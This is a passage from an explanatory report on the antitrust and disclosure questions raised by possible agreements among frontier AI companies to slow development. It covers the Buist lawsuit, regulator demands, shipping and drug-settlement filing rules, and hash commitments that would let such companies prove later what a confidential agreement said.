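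The plaintiffs must also prove harm. According to Levine, they argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden overcharge. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a court valued the lost improvement at 5% of the price, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. But the plaintiffs would have to establish how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and they concede that no effect on products has appeared yet. An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone carries it out, though it is harder to prove when nobody has visibly acted on it.

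The known court disputes so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early October, the first case conference was scheduled for 23 December. There is no known ruling on whether the complaint meets the *Twombly* standard, and no court has found that the four companies agreed to anything.

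Even a final result may say little about a secret agreement.

| Possible outcome | What outsiders would learn about an agreement |
|---|---|
| The judge dismisses the complaint as implausible | The allegations were too thin; the companies may or may not have agreed |
| The complaint survives | An agreement is plausible if the allegations are true |
| The companies win after disclosing their documents, for lack of evidence of an agreement | The plaintiffs searched the files and did not find enough |
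| The parties settle | Usually nothing, since defendants rarely admit liability |
| A jury finds for the plaintiffs | An agreement was more likely than not, but the jury may have relied only on public statements |

### What courts and agencies can compel

In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must produce relevant evidence, the *Buist* plaintiffs could ask for the working group's agendas, messages between chief executives, drafts of the essay sent to anyone outside Anthropic before 12 September, and training schedules that would show whether a company changed its plans after speaking to a rival. They could also question executives under oath and subpoena organisations that are not defendants, such as an evaluator.

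Discovery has limits. Companies can withhold their lawyers' confidential advice, and those lawyers probably took part in any serious negotiation about pace. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public file, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may read an agreement that the public never sees. Trials are more open, and the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became available through one. A lawsuit also helps before discovery begins, because companies that know of a claim must preserve relevant records, including chat messages they might otherwise delete.

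Regulators can demand evidence before suing. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and competition law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These demands work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported them the next day. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

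The details depend on one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) makes clear. According to that person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about:

- security incidents;
- safeguarding practices;
- marketing;
- privacy policies.

The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI organisations and to make top executives testify about their products. The reported requests do not cover agreements between the companies, so they are not evidence that the FTC suspects a secret agreement.

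The investigation's file on safeguards could still include relevant documents, such as a testing contract with a competitor or an internal memo explaining that a public promise has an exception. In a deception case, the FTC could compare what one company told customers with what its own documents show, without having to prove that two companies agreed. This may be the easier way to catch a misleading side term, if the public promise mattered to consumers. The public might wait a long time for the result, because the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

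Leniency gives a participant a reason to come forward without a subpoena. Under the US Justice Department's programme, the first company to report a criminal cartel and cooperate fully can avoid prosecution, while the others can still be prosecuted. Suppose two companies have a secret cartel and each would face a $100 million fine if caught. If investigators have a 10% chance of discovering it unaided, the expected fine for staying silent is $10 million. If there is also a 30% chance that the other company confesses first, the expected fine rises to $37 million (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 100), so most of the pressure to confess comes from distrust of the other company.

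The pressure to confess in exchange for leniency may be weak for AI safety agreements. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for plain cartels, such as price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets. Executives who believe their safety arrangement is lawful see nothing to confess, and a company that did confess would be describing its own safety policy as a crime. A company granted leniency could also still face civil lawsuits, although it may owe less in damages if it helps the plaintiffs. Leniency programmes are most likely to expose agreements that the members privately think are indefensible, such as a "safety delay" meant to protect sales of older models.

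### How legal risk affects the record

An executive who fears a lawsuit may refuse to discuss the pace of AI development with a competitor. This stops cartels, but it can also stop a useful safety measure that no company is willing to take alone. The law firm article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal analysis, warns that private plaintiffs may sue even over cooperation that regulators accept, so approval from regulators may not be enough reassurance.

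Other executives may keep talking but stop taking notes. That would leave less evidence for a court to find, and less for the executives themselves to rely on if they later disagreed. The oral promise about training on FrontierMath caused this kind of problem even though it involved no antitrust risk. Lawyers can improve the record of approved subjects, for example by insisting on an agenda and attending the meeting. The Mondaq article advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly and limit exchanges of sensitive information. A meeting run this way might still produce a detailed record of what was said about jailbreaks and no record of a phone call about release dates that followed it.

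Legal risk can also push coordination into public statements, because a chief executive may think it safer to publish a proposal and let rivals respond than to call them. This helps outsiders, who can read the same dated statements as the rivals. *Buist* will test how safe this approach is. If the court treats an essay and some approving posts as an illegal agreement, executives will have a reason to say less in public. If it dismisses the case, they may conclude that they can coordinate openly as long as nobody promises anything specific. Vague statements, which outsiders cannot verify, would then be legally safer than clear ones.

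### Threat information and release dates

When one developer tells another about a new jailbreak, the other can fix its model. Customers get safer products, and both companies remain free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. If the two instead agree not to release new models before June, each gives up a decision it would otherwise have made under pressure from the other, and customers cannot turn to one company when the other delays. This is the main reason competition law treats the two kinds of cooperation differently.

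American regulators took this view of cyber threats in 2014, when the FTC and the Justice Department jointly stated that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the Mondaq article, their statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs or business plans. This reasoning, according to the same article, probably does not settle whether companies may coordinate on AI capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

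Several kinds of safety cooperation fall between a jailbreak warning and a shared release date.

| Cooperation | What each company still decides alone | Likely antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and attack methods | Products, prices and timing | Low |
| Testing each other's released models | Products, prices and timing | Low, if the tests reveal no plans |
| Setting common standards for testing and audits | Most things, unless the standards exclude competitors | Moderate |
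| Agreeing to halt at a capability threshold until a model passes a safety test | How to pass the test | High, because failing it stops development |
| Agreeing on a release date or a cap on training | Little about the pace of progress | Highest |

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly negotiating an agreement of the second kind in the table. Fladgate reports that they want a legally binding contract to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses, in which each promises not to keep the other's data. If signed, the contract would not restrict either company's releases.

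Safety information can also be competitively sensitive. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, may warn one another about dangerous capabilities. A warning that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen is valuable for safety, but it also reveals to competitors how advanced the model is and perhaps when it will be released. Sharing the warning doesn't amount to an agreement to slow down, though it could make such an agreement easier to reach and police.

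An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its stated purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable, a judgment the Court thought belonged to Congress. The plaintiffs in *Buist* similarly argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

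The best argument for pacing, which the engineers' case does not answer, is that an unsafe AI system may injure people who never bought it, and competition for customers does little to protect them. The rule of reason is poorly suited to this problem because it weighs effects on competition, not every benefit to society. If a slowdown would protect bystanders but leave subscribers worse off, a legislature can openly make that trade, but two chief executives have no comparable authority. However, legislatures may act too slowly, which is why the companies started discussing voluntary measures.

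### The argument over an antitrust waiver

An antitrust waiver is a government's assurance that it will not prosecute specified cooperation between competitors. AP reports that Amodei, in his September essay, wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between the companies or at least permit them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to cooperate on safety.

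Officials have mostly been unsympathetic to the request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called himself "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned their sincerity. He compared the combination to "moat-digging", meaning that regulation would keep challengers out while the exemption would let incumbents stop competing with one another.

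The Justice Department has been more welcoming, though it hasn't offered an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads its Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work. He said anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to the Mondaq article. The department is reportedly considering new guidance.

Two former enforcers agree that no exemption is necessary. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe.

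Kanter and Lehane therefore agree that much safety cooperation is already legal, but this does not mean Kanter supports pacing. The Mondaq article reports that he distinguishes sharing information about threats from an exemption that could shelter cartel-like conduct. Amodei's narrower point still holds, since some conversations about pace may be legally risky even if sharing jailbreaks is not. Subscribers sued quickly, which shows that the risk is real. Critics reply that this risk is what keeps competitors from privately dividing up the future of an industry.

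The companies may want more than Amodei publicly requested. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A "narrow waiver" for conversations might not cover such a slowdown.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, and that the public argument over AI safety had given their effort new significance. The proposal is associated with Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. No later vote or enacted exemption has come to light. Senator Josh Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption" at a hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability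 Rules*.

The form of any protection would matter as much as its scope. The Mondaq article points out that an agency can explain how it intends to use its powers but cannot create a new exemption from a statute. Justice Department guidance might persuade a judge, but only Congress could stop subscribers from suing. An exemption broad enough to end such lawsuits would also end the discovery that comes with them, and nobody would have a reason to seek leniency for conduct that was now legal. Outsiders would lose two of the few ways to find out what the companies had agreed to, though Congress could replace them by requiring the companies to file the text of their agreement in return for the exemption.

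## Disclosing private agreements to a regulator or to the public

Congress could offer AI developers the same bargain that ocean shipping lines have. Competing lines may agree on rates, or on how many ships to run, with immunity from antitrust law, but they must file the agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent US agency. According to the FMC's *Agreement Monitoring*, the agency then collects data from the members and can go to court to stop an agreement that unreasonably raises costs or reduces service. Five other disclosure rules are also useful comparisons for AI.

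| Agreement | What the parties disclose | When | Who can read it | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research venture or standards body | Members, activities and aims | Within 90 days | Antitrust agencies; the public gets a short notice | Triple damages remain possible |
| Plan sent to the Justice Department for a business review | All documents and oral understandings | Before acting on the plan | The Department, then normally the public | No penalty, but no assurance either |
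| Drug-patent settlement | Full text, related deals and unwritten terms | Within 10 business days | Antitrust agencies; the public gets yearly totals | Daily fines |
| Ocean carrier agreement | Full text, and sometimes minutes and data | Usually 45 days before it takes effect | Everyone, except for the minutes and data | Fines for acting on it |
| Material contract of a listed company | Text with some terms blacked out | Notice within four business days, text later | Everyone, except for the redactions | Liability under securities law |
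| Treaty between UN members | Full text | "As soon as possible" | Everyone | The parties cannot invoke it before UN bodies |

### Rewards, deadlines and loopholes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives companies an incentive to disclose joint ventures. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that members of a joint venture that files a notice can limit what they owe a successful antitrust plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple damages. In the earlier hypothetical about chatbot subscribers, this would save the defendants $240 million.

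A pacing agreement might not qualify, because the Act covers joint research or production ventures and bodies that write standards, and an agreement to do less research is hard to describe as either. Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. To qualify, a standards body such as the planned SAFA would have to be open and work by consensus, with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Even then, the Act's definition covers the body but not the companies taking part.

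The public learns little from the notices. The Justice Department publishes the members' names and a general description of the activity, and keeps the rest confidential. An observer could learn that an agreement exists, but not its exit conditions. The notice might also appear too late. For example, two developers could sign a contract on 24 February, announce a three-month delay on 1 March and file the notice on 25 May, a week before the delay ended.

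Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a special exemption for AI but welcomed official guidance, and some suggested these letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many held each view.

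The Code of Federal Regulations' *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) requires applicants to submit complete copies of the operative documents and detailed statements of any oral understandings. The Department makes the request and its answer public at the same time, and the supporting papers within 30 days. To withhold a paper, applicants must identify it, state the shortest period of secrecy they need and show good cause. Requiring a reason and an end date for secrecy would be a sensible default for AI agreements too.

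The procedure is slow for developers responding to an emergency. For joint ventures and exchanges of information, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* sets a target of 60 to 90 days if the applicants supply the specified documents at the start. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Developers who wanted to begin a three-month delay the week after a serious incident could not wait that long. They also could not begin first and ask afterwards, because the Department reviews only proposed conduct.

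Shipping lines face a similar wait, but anyone can read and comment on their agreements during it. Under the U.S. Code's *Content requirements*, the FMC must send out a notice of a new agreement within seven days of filing, and the agreement normally takes effect on the 45th day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Action on Agreements* (2019) lets the FMC shorten the wait for urgent cases, but not to less than 14 days after the notice appears. The same rules require members of some agreements to submit minutes within 21 days of each meeting. The FMC keeps these confidential but can give them to Congress.

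All of this depends on the parties filing their agreements. According to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Two Car Carriers Pay $2.3 Million in Penalties*, the commission's staff alleged that the Japanese lines K Line and NYK had coordinated vehicle shipments with other carriers for several years without filing the agreements. The two lines paid to settle and admitted no violation.

Listed companies in the United States must disclose contracts outside the ordinary course of business if they are material, meaning important to investors. Companies may redact terms they judge to be both immaterial and normally private, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask to see the full text. Boone, Floros and Johnson reported in 2016 that nearly 40% of companies going public had redacted information from their filings. The materiality test leaves a larger gap for AI safety, because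 an agreement on testing dangerous models could matter a great deal to the public and still be too small to affect Alphabet's share price.

Governments accepted a duty to publish their agreements after the First World War, partly because of Wilson's call for open covenants. The League of Nations declared that unregistered treaties were not binding. The milder Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty so that the UN can publish it, but a party to an unregistered treaty loses only the right to invoke it before UN bodies. In Qatar v. Bahrain (1994), the International Court of Justice held that missing or late registration does not invalidate an agreement. Two governments that never expect to argue about their treaty in public therefore lose almost nothing by keeping it secret.

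There is little evidence on whether these rules change behaviour. The FMC studies how shipping agreements affect rates and service, but this does not measure the effect of publishing them. No comparable measurement is known for research notices, business reviews or treaty registration. Drug settlements are the exception, because the FTC has counted them since 2004.

### What filing did to drug settlements

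When a company wants to sell a generic copy of a brand-name drug, the brand's owner often sues it for patent infringement. The two may settle by agreeing to keep the copy off the market until a set date. If the brand's owner also pays its rival, it may be buying a delay, during which patients keep paying the higher price. These settlements are a useful comparison for pacing because they too involve a competitor agreeing to release a product later than it might have.

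Both companies must file the agreement with the FTC and the Justice Department. *Medicare Prescription Drug and Improvement Act Requires Drug Companies to File Certain* (2019), the FTC's instructions, also covers any other agreement the parties made within 30 days of the settlement, which makes it harder to move the payment into a separate contract. If a term exists only orally, each party must describe it in writing. The FTC does not approve or reject the agreements, and its silence does not mean it sees no problem.

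The FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021* includes totals for every year since the rule began. The table gives some of them.

| Fiscal year | Final settlements | Settlements that paid the generic company and restricted its sales | The same, excluding those that paid only legal fees below $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
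| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The most suspicious settlements, in the last column, rose from none to 33 in the first eight years, although every company involved knew the FTC would read its filing. They became rare only after June 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that such payments can violate antitrust law. The FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2015* links the fall to that ruling. Disclosure alone evidently did not stop companies from paying for delay while they thought it was legal, but it did let the agency see how common the practice was and measure the later change.

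The totals also suggest that companies adapted. In several cases, the FTC had accepted orders that allowed payments of up to $7 million for legal fees. In 2021, all 33 settlements with both an explicit payment and a restriction described the payment as legal fees, and these payments averaged about $3 million. Some may be ordinary legal bills and others may have been kept below the limit, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts.

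Even with the full text, the FTC sometimes could not tell whether a clause amounted to a payment, and it put 17 of the 2021 settlements in a category called "possible compensation" for this reason. One such clause reduces the royalties that the generic company owes if the brand-name company starts selling its own generic. A regulator reading an AI agreement would have similar trouble with a clause in which one developer rents computing power to another at an unusual price.

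The 2021 figures also show how common exit conditions are. The FTC counted 167 settlements that restricted a generic company's sales for a time but let it start before the patents expired. In 166 of them, certain events would bring the start date forward, and one of the most common was another company selling a generic version. The exit condition in the invented contract between developers A and B closely resembles this. Competitors who agree to wait seem to want this protection almost every time, so if a public promise of a joint delay mentions no exit condition, it is worth asking whether one exists.

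The Plavix case shows how a company can evade a filing rule and how it can be caught. In 2006 Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the heart drug Plavix, proposed a settlement with the generic maker Apotex. In it, Bristol-Myers promised not to launch its own generic version for the first six months after Apotex entered the market. The FTC questioned the promise, so Bristol-Myers removed it and filed a revised agreement. According to the FTC, the company had told Apotex orally that it would still keep the promise. Apotex mentioned this in the cover letter to its own filing. The FTC then asked Bristol-Myers to certify under oath that the written agreement was complete, and the company did so.

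Bristol-Myers pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007 and paid $1 million, then paid a $2.1 million civil penalty in 2009. These were the maximum amounts, but together they equaled less than eight hours of sales of Plavix, which sold more than $3.5 billion in 2006, according to the Department of Justice. The rule worked because both companies had to file separately and Apotex told the truth. If Apotex had also kept quiet, the FTC would have received two matching, incomplete filings.

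Enforcement has otherwise been light. In 2011 FTC staff found that three drug companies had failed to report agreements, and the agency took no action against them. Cooley's *Agreements Involving Biosimilars Must Be Reported to FTC and DOJ* (2018) reports that the maximum penalty was then $14,666 a day, or about $5.4 million for a year without filing. A frontier developer could treat that as a minor expense, so an AI filing rule would need larger fines or a different penalty, such as the loss of a legal protection.

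### When inspectors know terms that legislators do not

Disclosing terms only to an expert body creates a different problem, which became clear during the debate over the Iran nuclear agreement. Iran signed a "road-map" with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors would check its compliance, in July 2015, the same day it concluded the agreement with six world powers. The road-map set out how the agency would resolve old questions about Iran's suspected weapons research. Its text was public, but it referred to two separate arrangements that were confidential, including one about the military site at Parchin. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo learned of them from IAEA officials in Vienna and called them secret side deals.

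Congress had 60 days to review the nuclear agreement, under a law that required the president to hand over any side agreements. The administration said that it did not have the two documents, although its negotiators knew the contents and could brief members behind closed doors. In August the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told senators that he could not show them the text because the agency had a duty of confidentiality to the states it inspected.

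That duty helps inspectors get into sensitive sites, because governments trust them not to share everything with rival governments. But the agreement was worth little without good inspections, and members of Congress had to vote on it without being able to read how the inspections at Parchin would work. When AP reported from a draft that Iranians would collect the samples there themselves, Amano objected that his agency had not handed inspections over to Iran, but he could not publish the terms that might have proved it.

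On 10 September the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that the president had not met his duty to hand over the documents. On 21 September, four days after the review period ended, the IAEA confirmed that Iranians had taken samples at Parchin without inspectors present, under procedures the agency considered reliable. Since the agency could describe the method in September, it could probably have described it in July, when legislators needed it, without publishing either document. An AI regulator that has read a confidential agreement between developers should likewise be free to answer specific questions about it, such as whether it contains an exit condition.

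The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have made the best-known case for confidential disclosure to international bodies. They study governments that have intelligence about another state's violation but fear that publishing it would expose their sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) found that after the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, governments gave it more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The second result is harder to attribute to confidentiality, because many other factors affect whether a country builds such a facility. Their earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argues that publicising a violation can also do harm, because other states may conclude that cheating is common.

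Both arguments could apply to AI developers. Suppose B learns from a chip supplier that A is secretly training a new model during their delay. Announcing this would expose the supplier and might persuade other developers to stop waiting too. B could safely tell a regulator that could keep the information secret and had the power to investigate. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge the drawback that the informed party gains influence by choosing what to report. For example, B might report A's violation but not its own.

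In the nuclear cases, though, states knew the rule and kept only the evidence of a violation secret. This research therefore supports reporting breaches confidentially, but gives much less support to keeping the terms of an agreement from the people who are supposed to rely on it.

### Whether AI laws reach these agreements

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union is known to require developers to file or publish their agreements with one another. Some of these laws could still apply to a misleading promise.

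California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

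Suppose A announces its three-month delay as a way of managing catastrophic risk and does not mention the exit condition. If outside rivals release stronger models as often as in the earlier example, that condition has a 53% chance of applying within the three months. A would struggle to argue that a condition more likely than not to apply was immaterial. It might do better to argue that a release date is a commercial matter and not a statement about risk. No court is known to have ruled on a case like this. Only the state's attorney general can bring one, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

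New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it restricts misleading statements. It is not known to require developers to disclose agreements with rivals.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes a little closer to requiring such disclosure. Developers that sign its safety chapter must explain in their frameworks whether and how input from outside actors, including governments, influences decisions to proceed with a model. A contract with a rival that postpones a release could count as such input, although the drafters may have been thinking mainly of governments. Developers send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself lets the Commission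 request information it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the law.

No 2026 stock-market filing by a frontier developer is known to mention a private agreement with rivals on safety or pace. This is weak evidence that no agreement exists, because the larger listed companies might consider one immaterial. Companies preparing to list, as Anthropic is reportedly doing, can also submit a draft filing to the SEC confidentially and publish it as late as 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors. But a prospectus must describe the main risks of the business, so a contract that could stop a developer from releasing its next product would be hard to leave out.

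### A statement to publish with a commitment

Developers could close much of this gap themselves by publishing a short statement with each public commitment. It would identify the parties, give the date they first discussed the subject, and disclose whether written terms exist. It would also list any exit conditions and private definitions, name those who have read the full text, and give a date for the text's release.

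The table fills in such a statement for the invented delay by A and B. All its details are made up.

| Item | Statement published by A and B on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Parties | A and B. No other developer has joined. |
| First contact | 12 January, in a call between the chief executives. |
| Written terms | We signed a contract on 24 February. We have no other written or oral terms on this subject, and neither of us gives the other anything in return. |
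| Exit conditions | Neither of us will release a new model before 1 June, unless another developer releases one that scores higher than both our current models on a named public test. Whichever of us uses this exception will announce it within 24 hours. |
| Private definitions | "Release" means giving anyone outside the company access, except for up to 50 safety testers. "New model" includes an update that raises our score on the named test by more than five points. |
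| Who has read the full text | Our boards, executives and lawyers, a named auditor and the regulator. |
| Release of the full text | 1 July, except for a security annex, which we will publish on 1 January. The auditor confirms that the annex contains no exit conditions or definitions. |

An outsider can now judge whether A's release on 20 April broke its promise. The release was allowed if an outside rival's model passed the named test on 10 April, and was a breach if no model did. The outsider can also learn from the statement that the two announcements report one decision, and that the delay may well be shorter than three months.

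The statement denies any other terms because of the Plavix case. A company can leave an oral promise off a list without quite lying, but denying that the promise exists would be a lie. The statement mentions favours because, in the drug settlements, the payment was often the reason to suspect the delay. Both companies should sign the statement separately, so that either can contradict the other.

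A developer that has talked to its rivals without agreeing to anything can use the same form. It might write that it discussed embedded evaluators with two competitors on three dates in August and made no agreement. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published such statements on 12 September 2026, outsiders would not have had to piece together the talks from a press briefing and anonymous sources. A developer that had not talked to any rivals could say so in one sentence.

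Executives may object that they will speak less freely if they have to report their contacts. But the statement would reveal the date of the first call, not what anyone proposed, and it would appear only when the companies made their public commitment, so failed talks would stay private. Some executives might still avoid an early call because it would look bad later, but this seems less harmful than publishing the negotiations.

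The legal objection is stronger, because an antitrust plaintiff could use the statement to prove that an agreement existed. Companies confident that their arrangement is lawful could accept that risk, and could first ask for a business review letter if they had time, but companies with doubts would follow their lawyers' advice and publish nothing. A voluntary statement will therefore work best for testing and information sharing and worst for joint slowdowns, where outsiders most need it. The obvious remedy would be to make the statement a condition of any future legal protection.

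The burden on small companies depends on what triggers the duty. The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) applies its rule to every carrier, and *FMC Collects $135,000 in Penalty Payments* quotes the commission's chairman as saying that carriers are liable whatever their market share. (Siem Car Carriers, the company in that case, had reported itself, which the FMC considered when setting the amount.) A similar rule for AI could make two start-ups file papers every time they shared a safety test. If the duty applied only to companies that announce a safety commitment, the two could share their test privately without filing anything. A small company that wanted public credit for a promise would have to fill in seven lines. Large developers would probably find this harder, because they would need to ask many more of their employees what they had said to competitors.

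### What tiers and delays leave unsolved

The statement works with tiered disclosure, which gives the public, a regulator and an auditor different amounts of detail about the same agreement. In this example, the public would read the seven lines and the regulator would read the whole contract. The auditor would also see the internal records needed to check whether the parties are keeping the agreement.

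Tiered disclosure addresses most of the security objection. A list of jailbreaks or a training schedule can stay with the regulator, and nothing in the seven lines would help an attacker. An exit condition might occasionally refer to a dangerous capability that the parties would rather not describe, in which case the public version could mention "a specified biological capability" and only the regulator would see the test. SB 53 already treats published safety documents in roughly this way. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

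The public still has to trust the regulator. As the Iran dispute showed, a legislator who distrusts an agreement may not be reassured to hear that an inspector has read it. The regulator may also miss something, as the FTC's "possible compensation" category suggests, or be reluctant to criticise companies whose cooperation it needs. Giving the text to a second reader with different interests, such as a legislative committee, would help with both problems but would make a leak more likely.

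A regulator can reliably compare the public statement with the contract because both are written down, but it cannot check either against an agreement made by phone. If A and B privately agreed to treat any strong result by an outside rival as a reason to release, whatever the named test showed, the contract and the statement would match but both would misrepresent what the companies had agreed. The regulator would need one of the parties to report this, as Apotex did, or an employee to come forward.

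Delayed publication gives the companies a reason to be accurate even if they think the regulator will not look closely, because everyone will be able to check the statement against the contract from 1 July. They should set the publication date at the start. Nobody set a date for disclosing the promise about the Jupiter missiles, so there was always a reason to keep waiting.

Releasing the terms of an agreement later cannot help people who have already acted on the announcement. A legislator might vote against a safety bill in April because two leading developers are already holding back, then learn from a contract published in July how easily they could leave the agreement. Exit conditions and private definitions therefore belong in the first public statement, while prices, schedules and technical annexes can usually wait.

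The public would also need to know that the text released in July was the one the companies signed in February, since A and B could write a more flattering version in the meantime. The regulator could guard against that by keeping a copy of the signed text. A and B could also publish a hash commitment when they sign, which is a code that doesn't reveal the text but lets them prove later what it said.

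## Fixing the text of a confidential agreement so that it can be proved later

A hash commitment would show whether A and B had rewritten their contract between signing it on 24 February and publishing it on 1 July, even if no outsider had seen the original.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a completely different code. Anyone who has the file can calculate its code, but there is no known practical way to recover the file from the code.

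Cryptographers formalised commitment schemes in the 1980s, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which applies them to sealed declarations about weapons. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains, a party can publicly post a commitment, here a code computed from the agreement's text, and "open" it later by revealing the text. The code must reveal nothing useful about the text (hiding), and the parties must be unable to find a different text that fits the same code (binding).

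A function that added up the digits in a contract would not bind A and B to one text. "Wait 3 months from 1 June" and "wait 1 month from 3 June" both add up to 4, so A and B could publish the number 4 and later reveal whichever text suited them. With a 256-bit hash, finding two texts that have the same hash by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second.

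### The procedure

A and B would take five steps:

1. They sign the final text digitally and include both signatures in the file. Without the signatures, the code would show only that somebody had the text, not that both companies had agreed to it.
2. They add a random value of 32 bytes, *r*, to which both contribute, so that neither can make it easy to guess.
3. They calculate H(text, *r*), where H is the hash function.
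4. They send the code to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed record of the date and time. They print the code and this record in their announcement on 1 March.
5. On 1 July they publish the file and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code from March.

A and B add the random value *r* because contracts are easy to guess. Suppose a rival has seen the standard wording and lacks only the start date and the length of the delay. With 365 possible dates and 20 possible durations, there are 365 × 20 = 7,300 possible texts. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in under a second, and the one whose hash matches the published code is the contract. With *r* added, the rival must also guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a 78-digit number.

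A and B have to fix the length of *r* in advance. Otherwise, if they joined the text and the random value, a contract ending in "days of delay: 3" followed by a random value beginning with 0 would give the same code as one ending in "days of delay: 30" followed by the rest of that value. They also need to keep the exact file, because saving it again in a word processor can change hidden data, and therefore the code, even if the wording stays the same.

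The timestamping service sees only the code, so it cannot leak the terms. Its record proves that the file existed by 24 February. A date supplied by the companies would prove much less, since they could have calculated the code the night before the announcement. Using two unrelated services would protect against one of them backdating a record.

A timestamp does not show that the file is recent. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, solve this by adding a second random number from an outside party. If A and B included a number that a regulator had first issued on 23 February, they could not have sealed the file before that day. They could still have agreed on the terms months earlier, so the number would do little to show when private talks became an agreement.

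### Revealing one clause out of eight

Under the basic procedure, A and B must reveal the whole text or nothing. This is awkward if the public statement says that "a specified biological capability" would end the delay, and an outside model then reaches that capability. A would want to prove what the clause required without publishing the security annex.

A hash tree lets developers A and B prove one clause of their agreement later without revealing the others. They hash each of the eight clauses with its own random value to get H1 to H8. They then hash these in pairs, so that H1 and H2 give H12, and keep pairing and hashing the results until one hash remains. They publish only that top hash. To reveal clause 3 later, A supplies the clause, its random value and three other hashes. An outsider uses these to recompute the top hash and checks that it matches the published one.

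| Step | What the outsider hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clause 3 and its random value | H3 |
| 2 | H3 and H4, which A supplies | H34 |
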